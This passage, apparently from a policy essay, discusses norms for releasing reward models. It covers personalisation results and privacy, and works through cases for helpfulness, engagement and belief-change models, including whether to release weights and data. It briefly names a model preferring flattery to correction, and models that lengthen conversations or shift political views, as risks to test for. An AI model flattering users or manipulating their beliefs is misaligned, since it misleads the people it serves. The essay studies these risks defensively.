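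The available data suggest that personal preferences may be hard to learn from ordinary votes. When Eldagla and colleagues removed the individual part of their reward model on Community Alignment, its accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adapting the model to a new user with five comparisons made its predictions for that user about 1.2 points worse than using the shared preferences alone. The method could find strong individual differences. In artificial data with built-in disagreements, a person's own direction scored about 40 points higher than another person's.

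This doesn't show that people have the same tastes, because individual preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or the reward model may represent them poorly. But the result fits the small gains from personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. For now, a personalised approval model seems to need extra privacy protection more than a separate rule on persuasion. Comparisons linked to one person can reveal that person's politics or health, even if the reward model makes poor use of the comparisons.

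### Three worked cases

The table applies these norms to three releases. The judgements are original suggestions.

| | General helpfulness model | Engagement model | Belief-change model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Raters, instructions and share of AI labels | Behaviour logged, product and dates | Topics, rating scale and time between measurements |
| Test | Belief change, if unusually accurate or widely sourced | Whether users are later glad of the time they spent | Belief change and accuracy of the chosen replies |
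| Weights | Open | Open for a small, specialised product; restricted for a general assistant | Approved auditors only |
| Data | Open, with raters' consent | Same as the weights | Small test sets open, large training sets restricted |

Suppose a university trains a helpfulness model with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 public comparisons. It should publish the weights, explain where the comparisons came from, and report how often the model prefers flattery to correction. A £10,000 persuasion test would be poor value because similar models are already available, but it would be worth the money if the university later trained a much better model on private votes from a popular chatbot.

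An engagement model needs a different test, because it could keep people talking for hours without changing their views. For example, a small company whose app offers conversations with fictional detectives might want to publish a model that predicts whether a user will send another message. Before release, it could randomly assign users to chatbots with and without the model, then ask them a week later whether they were glad of the time they spent. If the model lengthened conversations by 20% but more people regretted them, the company should publish the finding and withhold the weights.

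If users were happier, an open release would be reasonable, since the model would probably work poorly on very different products. The company should still remove private conversations from the data, because people tell fictional characters things they wouldn't post in public. For a similar model trained on a general assistant's users, even a good result wouldn't justify releasing the weights, because the model could work on many more products and outsiders have no cheap way to build their own.

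Suppose a research group has 60,000 political conversations, with opinions measured before and after, and has trained a small open model to predict the change. It could publish its methods, average results and a test set of perhaps 1,000 conversations whose participants had agreed to their release. It should keep the weights and the remaining conversations private and offer auditors batch averages. If a safety researcher asked for the weights to train a chatbot with a penalty for political persuasion, the group could run that training itself and hand over only the finished chatbot.

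This would slow down anyone who wanted the group's model, but it wouldn't stop a wealthy campaign from paying for its own survey. No release norm would affect a company that measured its users' opinions, trained a belief-change model and never published it. In the EU, the ban on manipulation could still apply to the company's chatbot, but only if the chatbot used banned techniques and was likely to cause significant harm. To learn that the belief-change model existed, a regulator would need the power to ask what the company had trained its chatbot to maximise.
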